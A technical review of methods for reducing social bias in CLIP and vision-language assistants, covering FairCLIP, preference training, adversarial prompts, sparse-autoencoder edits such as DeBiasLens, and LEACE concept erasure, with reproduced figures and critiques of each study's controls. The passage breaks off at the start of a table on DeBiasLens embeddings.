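They ran the official code with only the last problem corrected. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with FairCLIP on ViT-B/16 in the original study and the reproduction. Each figure is an average over three runs.

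| Attribute | DPD, original | DPD, reproduction | AUC, original | AUC, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15.4 → 6.1 | 8.8 → 11.8 | 67.8 → 70.2 | 70.1 → 66.3 |
| Gender | 4.3 → 0.8 | 3.0 → 5.7 | 67.8 → 69.8 | 70.1 → 65.7 |
| Ethnicity | 8.9 → 9.1 | 11.4 → 5.5 | 67.8 → 69.3 | 70.1 → 65.3 |
| Language | 11.1 → 7.3 | 7.4 → 5.3 | 67.8 → 70.1 | 70.1 → 64.2 |

In the reproduction, the gaps for race and gender widened, while those for ethnicity and language narrowed. None of these changes is reliable. For example, the average gap for race rose from 8.8 to 11.8, but the standard deviations were 5.7 and 6.8. Accuracy fell more consistently, by four to six points on every attribute. On ViT-L/14, the gaps moved in the same directions, but AUC fell only for race and gender.

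Bakker and colleagues also wrote a version that follows the published formula. For gender, it did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or slightly better (a DPD of 1.6 against 3.0, with almost the same AUC). For race, its AUC was only 59.5%, possibly because they had tuned its settings on gender.

The official code did minimize its own penalty. Training for race brought the Sinkhorn distance for Black patients down to 31, compared with 12,182 after ordinary fine-tuning. Diagnoses did not become fairer, probably because the penalty concerns a different quantity. It evens out how well scans match the patients' own notes across groups, but the groups can still differ in which of two short phrases their scans are closer to, and that determines the diagnosis.

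Training on one attribute also had odd effects on the others. The next table gives the DPD that Bakker and colleagues measured on ViT-B/16 for each combination:

| Gap measured for | Trained on race | Trained on gender | Trained on ethnicity | Trained on language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 11.8 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| Gender | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Ethnicity | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Language | 11.8 | 16.0 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

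The model trained on gender had the widest gap on every attribute, including gender. The one trained on language had the narrowest gap on every attribute except gender, where its gap was nearly the narrowest. It was also the least accurate, and its gap on race has a standard deviation of 9.9. Some of its apparent fairness could come from giving almost everyone the same diagnosis, since a model that does so has a DPD near zero.

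Bakker and colleagues also tested two variants. Training on race and gender together gave no significant gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and applying the method to gender recognition on FairFace changed AUC by at most 0.05 points. Other papers, including *Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), have adopted the penalty.

### LoRA and preference training

Fine-tuning every weight of a large assistant is expensive. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

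W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. LoRA restricts which changes training can make but doesn't determine the loss, so it works with any objective in this section. According to An and colleagues, Girrbach and colleagues found LoRA the most promising of the methods they tried on assistants.

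Preference training uses pairs of answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, give the loss as

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log p(y₊|x) − log p(y₋|x) ] )

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The standard version also compares both probabilities with those of the original model, which discourages training from moving too far away from it.

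The researchers asked assistants questions such as which gender would do a better job as a computer scientist, with options such as "both", "equal", "male" and "woman". For training, they treated an answer like "both" as preferred and one that named a group as rejected, so nobody had to write or rate answers by hand.

A model can answer "both" and still assign a far higher probability to "male" than to "female". A second loss term is meant to correct this. It is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the two groups and an even split, which is 0.19 when the probabilities are 80% and 20%. LoRA matrices were trained on the sum of the two terms, with a weight of 0.5 on the second.

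The "seesaw" in the title refers to a pattern inside the unedited models. An assistant processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can convert an intermediate layer's result into an answer. The share of fair answers peaked before the last layer, moved up and down over the last ten layers and then dropped suddenly at the end. Each layer adds new information to its input, and even within a single layer, the vector before this addition sometimes led to a fair answer while the vector after it led to a biased one, or the reverse.

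The post-hoc correction, RES-FAIR, is a feature-level edit. It averages the internal vectors that led to fair answers and those that led to biased ones. In the last layers, it removes the component along the biased average and strengthens the one along the fair average. The printed formula would reduce every internal vector to a multiple of the fair average, which would leave any model unable to answer ordinary questions. But accuracy on a standard set of questions about images barely changed (80.12% before and 80.01% after for Qwen2.5-VL-32B), so the code presumably keeps the rest of the vector.

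The table gives results for gender on PAIRS, a set of images that differ only in the person's gender or race. The first number in each cell is the share of fair answers and the second is the KL divergence, where lower is better.

| Model | Unedited | LoRA | DPO + KL | RES-FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.55 / 0.235 | 0.57 / 0.308 | 0.64 / 0.216 | 0.68 / 0.221 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.77 / 0.201 | 0.68 / 0.215 | 0.70 / 0.101 | 0.84 / 0.096 |
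| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.70 / 0.229 | 0.73 / 0.231 | 0.80 / 0.171 | 0.82 / 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.75 / 0.116 | 0.80 / 0.208 | 0.80 / 0.039 | 0.86 / 0.027 |

Lan and colleagues tested these four models for gender and race bias on two datasets, for a total of 16 comparisons. RES-FAIR had the highest share of fair answers in all of them. Plain LoRA fine-tuning raised that share in nine comparisons and lowered it in six, and it made the probabilities more lopsided in all 16. Preference training usually helped, but on LLaVA-NeXT-13B it lowered the share of fair answers in three of four comparisons while roughly halving the KL divergence.

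I would not read this as a general defeat for training.

The same team designed both the correction and the preference training. The main results leave out plain DPO, so the effect of the KL term remains unclear. The test is also small: PAIRS has 176 inputs for gender, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.86 is about ten answers per run. The fairness score counts answers such as "both" as fair, so a model that always answered "both" would get a perfect score. The KL divergence is an even weaker sign of fairness, because it also falls when a model becomes less confident about everything. All four models are open and much less capable than the strongest assistants of late 2026.

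### Learned prompts and an adversary

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, left both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trained only a few vectors that go in front of each text query. They used ten concepts that should have nothing to do with gender, such as "smart" and "attractive". For each photograph v, the similarities to the ten queries form a list s(v). A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the person's gender a from that list. Its loss is

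C = −Σ log m(a | s(v))

where m is the probability it gives to the correct gender. The adversary adjusts its own weights to make C small, while the prompt vectors change to minimize

L_CLIP − μC

where μ sets the strength of the debiasing. Because of the minus sign, the prompt vectors improve when the adversary does worse. Hirota and colleagues, who summarize the method, write that the prompt minimizes C as well, but this must be a slip, since it would help the adversary.

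Training therefore adjusts the adversary to lower its loss and the prompt vectors to raise it. If the adversary assigns 90% probability to the correct gender each time, its loss per photograph is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The prompt vectors then change so that the similarities reveal less about gender, the adversary learns to use whatever information remains, and the cycle repeats. The process can settle when the adversary can do no better than chance, at a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A higher loss wouldn't last, because a reliably wrong adversary could improve by reversing its answers. Removing gender information also conflicts with L_CLIP, which favours embeddings that match images to their captions, because gender often helps with this.

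In practice the two networks may never converge, and a different classifier could still recover the attribute even when the adversary cannot. Luo and colleagues also tried an adversarial loss on their eye scans, and it did not consistently improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

The learned prompt works best on queries like those it was trained on. In Hirota and colleagues' tests on FairFace, gender MaxSkew fell from 22.9 to 12.3 for adjectives but only from 33.7 to 29.9 for occupations, and it rose slightly for activities, from 19.5 to 20.0, probably because of the ten concepts used in training. The method also needs photographs with gender labels, which in practice are mostly collections of faces.

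### Small added modules

DeAR, which Seth and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the adversarial idea to image embeddings. CLIP stays frozen, and a single added layer r estimates what to subtract from an embedding v:

v′ = v − r(v)

An adversary is trained to predict the attribute from v′, and r is trained to make that prediction fail. A reconstruction loss keeps v′ close to v. Like the learned prompt, DeAR needs attribute labels. It also removes gender information from the features of photographs that plainly show the person's gender, which is a drawback if a user searches for women.

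A related method by Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) replaces the adversary with a direct measure of statistical dependence. Training makes the embeddings less dependent on the protected attribute and more dependent on the task's correct answers. The method needs labels for both the attribute and the task, and each new task requires new training.

SANER, the method of Hirota and colleagues, has no adversary and needs no attribute labels. It uses word lists to turn each caption into a neutral sentence and its "woman" and "man" versions. A small network r with two layers then adjusts the neutral sentence's embedding z:

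h = z + r(z)

The debiasing loss is the standard deviation of the cosine similarities between h and the gendered versions. If h has a similarity of 0.94 to the "man" sentence and 0.90 to the "woman" sentence, the mean is 0.92 and each similarity is 0.02 away from it, so the loss is 0.02. The loss is zero when the similarities are equal.

An embedding could satisfy this loss alone even if it had lost most of its meaning. Hirota and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction loss, with a weight of 0.1, and CLIP's contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.0001. Because both use the original caption, including any gender words, the network learns to change "a doctor" while leaving "a female doctor" mostly unchanged. Training took five epochs on about 171,000 captioned COCO images.

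Hirota and colleagues tested versions of SANER for age and race as well as gender. For race, MaxSkew on FairFace fell from 62.2 to 49.3 for adjectives, from 57.4 to 45.7 for occupations and from 68.3 to 46.6 for activities. The reductions for age were smaller, for example from 121.1 to 112.6 for occupations. For age and activities, plain projection did slightly better than SANER (100.0 against 101.9). SANER evens out distances between sentences, but the photographs nearest to a neutral sentence can still be mostly of one group.

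### The case for training

The main argument for training is that a developer can specify the desired behaviour in the loss without knowing where in the network the bias sits. For example, if an assistant should say that it can't tell someone's job from a photograph, the developer can train it to say so. A feature edit works only if someone has found the right features first.

Fine-tuning can change both the image encoder and the language model at once. This matters most when bias is spread across many layers, as the seesaw results suggest it is. DeBiasLens edits only an assistant's image encoder, and at its normal mixing weight it had little effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Part of the bias may come from the language model, which such an edit doesn't change.

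Training can also avoid extra computation at run time. A fully fine-tuned model has the same size and speed as before, and so does a LoRA model once a developer has added BA to the original weights. Learned prompts and residual modules add a small step.

Finally, a developer can test the finished weights and release them only once they pass. Everyone who downloads the model then gets the debiased version, whereas users can skip a separate editing step. This protection is limited for open models because users can fine-tune them again, and the eye-scan results show that ordinary fine-tuning can open new gaps between groups.

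These advantages depend on a loss that represents the behaviour well. FairCLIP's penalty fell by a factor of several hundred for Black patients without reliably making diagnoses fairer. Lan and colleagues used a loss closer to the behaviour itself by training directly on the answers they wanted. Their preference training still produced fewer fair answers than RES-FAIR, even though the bias it had to correct was spread over many layers.

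## Does the edited feature explain the change in behaviour?

The main argument for feature-level debiasing is that people can see what it changes. An and colleagues criticize retraining for treating the surface symptoms of bias while ignoring the internal representations behind it, and they call DeBiasLens the first interpretable debiasing method for vision-language models. "Interpretable" could mean any of three things here:

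- A person can name the feature, for example by looking at the photographs that activate it most.
- Changing the feature changes the model's output.
- The change in output comes from that feature, and not from something else the procedure does along the way.

Editing a feature whose label matches the bias can still make the bias worse. In one experiment, Bărbălau and colleagues chose latents whose activity best tracked an image's similarity to prompts that name a gender, which is about as direct as a latent's label can be. When they projected those latents' encoder directions out of FairFace image embeddings, the gender balance of the search results got worse, with KL divergence rising from 0.130 to 0.346.

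An output can also improve for reasons unrelated to the feature. To rule this out, researchers need a control that repeats the whole procedure with a different feature.

### Switching off random latents

An and colleagues ran such a control on the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16. They switched off randomly picked latents and kept the rest of DeBiasLens the same, so the autoencoder still rebuilt every embedding. The table gives MaxSkew (multiplied by 100) on FairFace. "Chosen" means the latents selected for the attribute in that row.

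| Attribute | Weight 0.6: random | Weight 0.6: chosen | Weight 1: random | Weight 1: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Age | 95.8 | 83.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 |
| Race | 61.0 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 43.5 |

For gender, it makes almost no difference which latents are off.

The share of the total gain this leaves for the gender latents depends on the skew without any edit, and the published figures for that skew differ. The main results give 21.9 for unedited CLIP on adjective queries. A separate table of mixing weights gives 18.8 for unedited image embeddings, probably on the same queries, since its values at a weight of 0.6 match the main results. The text-encoder column of that table starts at 16.7, but the two columns should start at the same value because a mixing weight of zero leaves both encoders unedited. An and colleagues don't explain these differences.

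With either image baseline, random latents at full weight lower the skew almost as much as gender latents do, so about 99% of the improvement comes from passing the embedding through the autoencoder. Starting from 18.8, random latents lower the skew by 8.2 points and gender latents by 8.3. Starting from 21.9, the reductions are 11.3 and 11.4. A further test also supports this conclusion, as gender skew fell by 8.0% with the gender latents off, 8.1% with the age latents off and 7.9% with the race latents off.

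For age and race, the chosen latents clearly matter. At full weight, they bring age skew 17.4 points and race skew 14.1 points below the random control. But random latents are a weak comparison, because only 20 of several thousand latents are active for any one photograph, so a random latent is usually off already. A stricter control would switch off latents that are just as active but stand for something else, and the latents for other attributes come close to that. Age skew is 89.9 with the gender latents off, 87.8 with the race latents off and 72.7 with the age latents off, so the fall to 72.7 seems to depend on the age latents in particular.

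### Why rebuilding alone might reduce skew

In their supplement, An and colleagues offer an explanation that concerns the autoencoder as a whole. For a given set A of active latents, rebuilding an embedding amounts to multiplying it by a fixed matrix and adding a constant:

v̂ = M_A v + c_A

Different photographs activate different sets, so the matrix changes between photographs. A single direction w can separate women from men in the same way in every photograph only if wᵀM_A is the same for every set A, which almost never happens. They conclude that rebuilding breaks up the directions along which the groups had differed.

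This argument is weaker than it seems, because a classifier can be right most of the time without responding identically to every photograph. In the paper's own test, a linear classifier still recovered gender from the rebuilt embeddings 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.9% before.

A simpler explanation is that rebuilding the embeddings discards detail. If they match the query less well, the search results move closer to a random draw from the FairFace pool, which is half women and half men, and this would reduce gender skew. Object recognition also gets much worse at full mixing weight, which fits this explanation. The loss of detail would not explain the extra reductions in age and race skew, which depend on the latents chosen.

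### The text encoder and the assistants

The best defence of DeBiasLens comes from the text encoder, where An and colleagues report that switching off gender latents reduces gender skew and has almost no effect on other attributes such as age. A general loss of detail would probably affect age as well, so this is some evidence that the gender latents themselves are responsible. The paper shows the result in a chart without giving the values.

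The mixing weight also has a different effect in the text encoder. Gender skew falls from 16.7 with no edit to 7.1 at a weight of 0.6, then rises to 13.2 at a weight of 1. MaxSkew doesn't record which group is over-represented, so the rise may come from the edit overshooting and favouring the other gender, or from a skew in the rebuilt text embeddings themselves. If only the removal of the gender latents mattered, one would expect the skew to keep falling, at least until the edit overshot.

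For assistants, the evidence that particular latents matter is weaker. DeBiasLens improved InternVL2-8B's answers to questions that a picture can't settle. An and colleagues ran this test once with gender latents off and once with age latents off. At full mixing weight, both versions scored 87.87% on gender questions and 48.51% on age questions. A second scoring method also gave identical figures for both. The match could be a copying error. If it isn't, the choice between gender and age latents made no difference.

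The choice of latents did matter when An and colleagues selected them with a small set of synthetic faces. Gender latents then outperformed age latents by 1.75 points on gender questions, but also by 2.44 points on age questions. They acknowledge that latents are less specific in assistants than in CLIP.

### The same question for SEM

SEM-i is the version of SEM that needs no description of the bias. Guimard and colleagues published enough variants of it to separate the effects of its steps. The first variant takes the median of the ordinary CLIP embeddings of ten paraphrases, with no autoencoder. The second takes the median of the paraphrases' latents and decodes it without adjusting it. The full method also adjusts the latents. The table gives MaxSkew for stereotype queries on FairFace.

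| Variant | ViT-B/16, race | ViT-B/16, gender | ViT-L/14, race | ViT-L/14, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 0.795 | 0.346 | 0.798 | 0.326 |
| Paraphrases only | 0.669 | 0.325 | 0.626 | 0.262 |
| Paraphrases and autoencoder | 0.659 | 0.243 | 0.573 | 0.288 |
| Full SEM-i | 0.691 | 0.269 | 0.625 | 0.328 |

In all four columns, adjusting the latents made the results less fair than leaving them unchanged. For race on ViT-B/16, most of the improvement came from the paraphrases, which don't require an autoencoder, but for gender on the same model, most of it came from the autoencoder.

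The adjustment helped more in other tests. It reduced gender skew on UTKFace, another collection of face photographs, from 0.278 to 0.245 with ViT-B/16. It was often essential in classification. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/16, for example, it raised worst-group accuracy from 21.0% to 49.8%. The paraphrases alone did better still, reaching 56.3%, but with ViT-L/14 they reached only 40.0%, compared with 52.3% for the full method. For the variants that use descriptions of the bias, the published comparisons change how the latents are scored but always adjust them, so the adjustment's contribution remains unknown.

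A researcher can also avoid the problem by not rebuilding the embedding, as in the baseline of Bărbălau and colleagues. That baseline changes only the selected latents' contributions, so those latents must be responsible for both the fairer results on FairFace and the worse ones on CelebA. An and colleagues could also run DeBiasLens this way, and comparing the two versions would show directly how much their gender latents contribute.

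### How pure are the features?

Even when a latent causes the change, its name may describe only part of what it does. The "female" latent learned from CelebA also responds to a hairstyle, so switching it off would presumably affect searches for that hairstyle.

FairFace gave cleaner latents, but An and colleagues still found that 10 of 25 age latents respond mostly to one gender. A likely cause is that FairFace has equal numbers of women and men overall but not within each age band. A latent that responds to "woman in her twenties" reconstructs those photographs well, and the training loss does not reward separating the two attributes. At full mixing weight, switching off the age latents lowered gender skew more (to 9.2) than switching off the gender latents did (to 10.5).

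An and colleagues left the mixed latents on to check whether they were about age. Age skew rose by 5.3% and gender skew by 0.6%, so these latents matter more for age. A label such as "age" is therefore roughly right, but it omits their effect on gender.

Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the photographs that activate it most strongly. This can make the latent look purer than it is, because photographs that activate it weakly may have little in common with the strongest examples. The edit applies to those photographs as well.

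### Coordinates, directions and neurons

Zhao and colleagues describe bias in their paper's title as "a subspace, not a coordinate". A coordinate is one of the 512 numbers in a CLIP embedding, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, each of which usually involves many coordinates. Part of their evidence against editing coordinates is that the coordinates most useful for predicting different attributes overlap.

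That overlap is less striking than they suggest, because two random sets of 100 coordinates out of 512 would share about 20. Gender's overlaps with race (37) and age (31) are well above that, but age and race share 20, about what chance would produce.

Their case for subspaces is stronger. When they removed five directions that predict race, a new linear classifier's accuracy on race fell from 71.4% to 27.5%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Accuracy on gender didn't change, and accuracy on age fell by less than half a percentage point. A few directions can therefore hold most of the information a linear classifier uses to predict one attribute, but little of what it uses to predict the others.

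None of this counts directly against sparse autoencoders, because a latent corresponds to a direction, not a coordinate. But it may explain why switching off gender latents achieves so little in the image encoder. DeBiasLens picks one latent per group, so two for gender, while Zhao and colleagues needed several directions to remove most of the gender information. Switching off more latents may not solve this, since An and colleagues found that switching off every latent that passed their selection rule gave about the same skew as switching off only the top ones. The rest of the gender information may be in latents that the rule excludes, for example because they are active for fewer than 90% of women.

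Other researchers are moving towards features with several dimensions. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a method that uses a few dimensions to represent "rabbit" in a vision model, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A gender feature of this kind might be easier to remove as a whole, though harder to describe in a word.

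Autoencoders may also be unnecessary. The case for them assumes that a network's neurons, the individual units inside its layers, mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, also of Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2026 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If the same is true of CLIP's neurons, developers could edit them directly, without an autoencoder or its rebuilding error.

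An and colleagues included one method of this kind in their tests. They adapted MMNeuron, which looks for attribute-specific neurons in a model's own layers, and applied it to the larger version of CLIP. These are the gender MaxSkew values:

| Queries | Unedited CLIP | MMNeuron | DeBiasLens, text encoder | DeBiasLens, image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 19.9 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 12.0 |
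| Occupations | 31.5 | 23.5 | 27.6 | 20.4 |
| Activities | 23.2 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 17.2 |
| Stereotypes | 30.0 | 20.3 | 21.2 | 11.2 |

Editing neurons did slightly better than editing text latents on three of the four kinds of query, but worse than editing image latents on all four. Editing image latents also includes rebuilding, so its better results don't show that image latents are better features than neurons.

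### Negative results from language models

Sparse autoencoders became popular through work on language models, but several teams in that field have since reported disappointing results, which Bărbălau and colleagues summarize. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in data unlike the training data, and announced that they were giving such research lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) simulated a practitioner choosing among many kinds of classifier and found that adding classifiers based on autoencoder latents gave no consistent advantage.

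Those two results concern detecting a concept, not editing it. Farrell and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to debiasing when they tried to make language models forget dangerous or unwanted knowledge by changing latents. Setting latents to zero, as DeBiasLens does, was ineffective. Changing many latents at once removed knowledge, but with side effects at least as large as those of existing methods.

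These studies provide little evidence about how well autoencoders work on CLIP, where an embedding is a single vector rather than a long sequence of internal states. In the CelebA test of Bărbălau and colleagues, a direction built from 16 latents gave fairer search results than one from an ordinary linear classifier. Still, the language-model results show why autoencoders must be compared with simpler methods. Anyone with enough gender labels to choose latents could also use those labels to train a classifier and remove the direction it finds.

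### Does training have to be opaque?

Fine-tuning changes millions of weights at once, and nobody can tell what those changes mean by looking at the weights, but researchers can use an autoencoder to describe them. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, first measured how far ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, changes CLIP's features. Only 19% of the original features survived. The autoencoder trained on the original model reconstructed the new embeddings so poorly that a vector of zeros would have given a smaller error.

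Their method, SAE-FT, adds a penalty during fine-tuning. Let Δv be the change in an image's embedding compared with the original model, and Δz the change in its latents. The penalty is

λ₁ ‖Δv − W_dec Δz‖² + (λ₂/p) Σ |zₖ|

where p is the number of latents and the sum covers only those that were inactive for that image in the original model. The first term makes the autoencoder's features account for the change. The second discourages new features but leaves the model free to strengthen or weaken the ones it already used.

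With this penalty, 78% of the original features remained. In one example, the original model labelled a pirate ship as a schooner, and its "schooner" latent was more active than its "pirate ship" latent. After fine-tuning, the "pirate ship" latent was more active and the model labelled the image correctly. Since the fine-tuned model runs without the autoencoder, it has no reconstruction error.

SAE-FT reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, only 0.1 percentage points more than a plain penalty on ‖Δv‖², which preserved 67% of the features. Morelli and colleagues present the main benefit as control over which features change.

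They did not test fairness, and the penalty would not ensure it. A "male" latent is already active for a photograph of a male doctor, so fine-tuning could strengthen its influence on the label "doctor" without increasing the penalty. However, a developer could observe this and add a penalty on that latent. This would be a training-based method with a stated effect on named features.

MMDiff instead works after training. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) start with an autoencoder for a language model and continue training it on the same model after that model has learned to handle images. Each latent keeps its index, so they can compare its direction before and after this further training. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) had earlier used this kind of comparison to study spatial reasoning.

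Batra and colleagues keep the latents that respond to images and whose directions changed most. Among these, they look for latents that are much more active on a particular task, such as questions about where objects are. They discard any that stop responding when a neutral prompt replaces the question, since those were probably responding to words like "left". To test a latent, they project its direction out of every layer while the model processes text.

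Their results on PaliGemma 2, a small open vision-language model, include the kind of control that matters here:

| Directions removed | Change in spatial accuracy | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random latents | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Latents more active on the task, no other filter | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Latents that pass every filter | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Removing random directions changes little, so the procedure itself does almost no damage. The middle row shows how a feature can appear responsible for one ability when it supports many. The spatial figures overstate the effect on spatial questions in general, because the questions for each latent were selected for activating it strongly.

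Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten directions from a version of the model that had not yet gone through its final stage of training. Spatial accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points in that version and 12.3 points in the finished model, so the final stage had made the model depend more on these features. A similar comparison before and after fairness training could show whether the model had stopped using gender or had only learned to avoid certain answers, but MMDiff has no test on social bias.

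In their safety experiments, removing some latents made the model comply with fewer harmful requests, but in a minority of cases this was because it stopped producing sensible text, and the researchers had to filter those cases out. A bias score in such tests could improve for the same reason.

### What a visible edit allows

An edit that people can inspect is useful even when nobody has established why it works. A DeBiasLens edit is a short list of latents and a mixing weight, which a developer can log with each release. An auditor can look up the photographs that activate each latent and raise an objection if, for instance, one latent responds to hairstyles. The developer can then drop that latent or lower the mixing weight without retraining the model. Setting the weight to zero restores the original embeddings exactly.

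Retraining can sometimes be reversed too. A developer who keeps LoRA's added matrices separate can scale them down or remove them, and anyone who has saved the old weights can restore them. But LoRA's matrices have no part labelled "male" or "age" that an auditor could examine or a developer could remove separately.

How much an auditor can learn from the log depends on the tests behind it. For the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, an entry reading "gender latents off, gender skew down" would be accurate but misleading, because turning off random latents gave nearly the same result. Recording that control next to the edit would let an auditor see that the effect was not specific to the gender latents.

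## Can either approach guarantee that the attribute is gone?

An auditor can't tell from a log of edits whether someone could recover gender from the edited embeddings. For linear predictors, a formula can rule this out on the data used to fit it. For other classifiers, the main evidence is that particular attacks have failed so far.

### Equal averages

A linear predictor computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, plus a constant. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines embeddings as "linearly guarding" an attribute when no linear predictor of that attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The definition covers every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss of ordinary logistic regression.

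They prove that embeddings have this property exactly when every group has the same average embedding. If the averages are equal, a linear predictor gives women and men the same average output, because its average output for a group is its output at the group's average embedding. Replacing every output with that shared average can't increase a convex loss within either group, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

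Now suppose the averages differ. Take a logistic regression that ignores the embedding and gives everyone the same probability p of being a man, where p is the share of men. The slope of its loss with respect to the weights is

p(1 − p)(μ_women − μ_men)

where the two μs are the average embeddings. Since the slope isn't zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, and the constant guess is no longer the best.

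A nonlinear classifier can recover the attribute even when both groups have the same average features. Suppose group A has features (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and group B has features (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers of people at each point. Both averages are (0, 0), and logistic regression can do no better than give everyone a 50% probability of being in group A. But the product of the two features is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B, so a small neural network can learn to classify everyone correctly.

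The same example shows that linear guardedness limits a predictor's loss but not its accuracy. The line x + y = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three points, so guessing "A" on one side and "B" on the other is right for 75% of people. Logistic regression would not find this line, but an attacker could. Accuracy can be even higher when the groups are skewed. If 90% of one group are at 1 and the rest at −9, and the other group is the mirror image, both averages are 0, but the sign identifies the group 90% of the time.

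### The smallest edit that makes the averages equal

Belrose and colleagues prove that multiplying every embedding by a matrix and adding a constant achieves linear guardedness exactly when the matrix maps the differences between the group averages to zero. An attribute with two groups has only one such difference, so removing that one direction is enough. After Zhao and colleagues removed five directions, a linear classifier could still partly recover gender. Removing the difference between the averages would have reduced logistic regression to a constant guess, at least on the photographs used to compute the averages.

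Many matrices meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that meets it while changing the embeddings least, measured by the mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened embeddings vary with the attribute. The formula subtracts the average from an embedding, whitens the result, picks out the part related to the attribute, reverses the whitening on that part and subtracts it from the original embedding.

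For example, suppose an embedding has two coordinates, each with a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. Two equally large groups have averages of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Plain projection along the difference between these averages sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE sets it to half of the second coordinate, which also makes the averages equal because the second coordinate averages zero in both groups. A person at (3, 2) moves to (1, 2) with LEACE and to (0, 2) with projection. The mean squared change is 1.5 with LEACE and 2 with projection, because LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second can predict.

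The guarantee is exact only for the data used to derive the formula. New photographs from the same source will have slightly different averages, and photographs from another source may have very different ones.

The guarantee also covers only linear use of the embeddings. In an assistant, a language model with many nonlinear layers processes the image embeddings and could combine their features much as the product rule does. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer of a network, fitting each edit to the output of the layers already edited. They tested it by removing part-of-speech information from language models, not a protected attribute. They also warn that a network trained under such a constraint might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

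Even image search, which is nearly linear, can stay skewed. If the search score is the dot product of the image and text embeddings, photographs of women and men with the same average embedding will have the same average score for every query. But a search returns the highest-scoring images, and one group can have more of these if its scores vary more. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.03 for men and 0.02 for women. Above 0.26, there would be about 17 men for every woman.

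### What later classifiers can reveal

Developers often train another classifier on edited embeddings, for example to predict a person's profession. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that whether this classifier's answers reveal anything about gender depends on how many possible answers it chooses between.

There is a limit to how much a yes-or-no classifier's answers can reveal about gender. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for 60% of men and 50% of women, and the groups are equally large. Someone who guesses "man" after each yes and "woman" after each no will be right 55% of the time, so the classifier also works as a weak gender classifier. Therefore, if no linear classifier can identify gender correctly more than 52% of the time, any linear classifier's yes rates for men and women can differ by at most 4 percentage points.

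LEACE alone does not guarantee that the attribute is gone, because the limit depends on accuracy. In the four-point example, a classifier that uses the line x + y = 1 answers yes for half of group A and nobody in group B.

With four possible answers, the protection can fail completely. Suppose a classifier gives "nurse" a score of x + y, "pilot" −x + y, "chef" −x − y and "judge" x − y, and chooses the profession with the highest score. In the four-point example, everyone it labels a nurse or chef belongs to group A, and everyone it labels a pilot or judge belongs to group B. This can happen because choosing the highest score is not a linear operation, even though each score is linear. CLIP's zero-shot classification also computes one similarity score per label and chooses the highest.

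Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled by gender and profession. They embedded the biographies with BERT, an early language model, and trained a projection to remove gender. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed little about gender across the 15 pairs tested. The researchers then trained classifiers to reveal gender through their answers, and four to eight possible answers were enough to recover it almost completely. These answers did not correspond to real professions, so the experiment shows what an attacker could achieve, not how much a typical profession classifier reveals.

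### Reading gender from DeBiasLens embeddings

DeBiasLens offers no such guarantee, and a classifier can still easily predict the attributes from its embeddings. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on each attribute, alongside the gender MaxSkew (multiplied by 100) that An and colleagues report for the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Mixing weight | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy | Race accuracy | Gender MaxSkew |
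|---|---|---|---|---|
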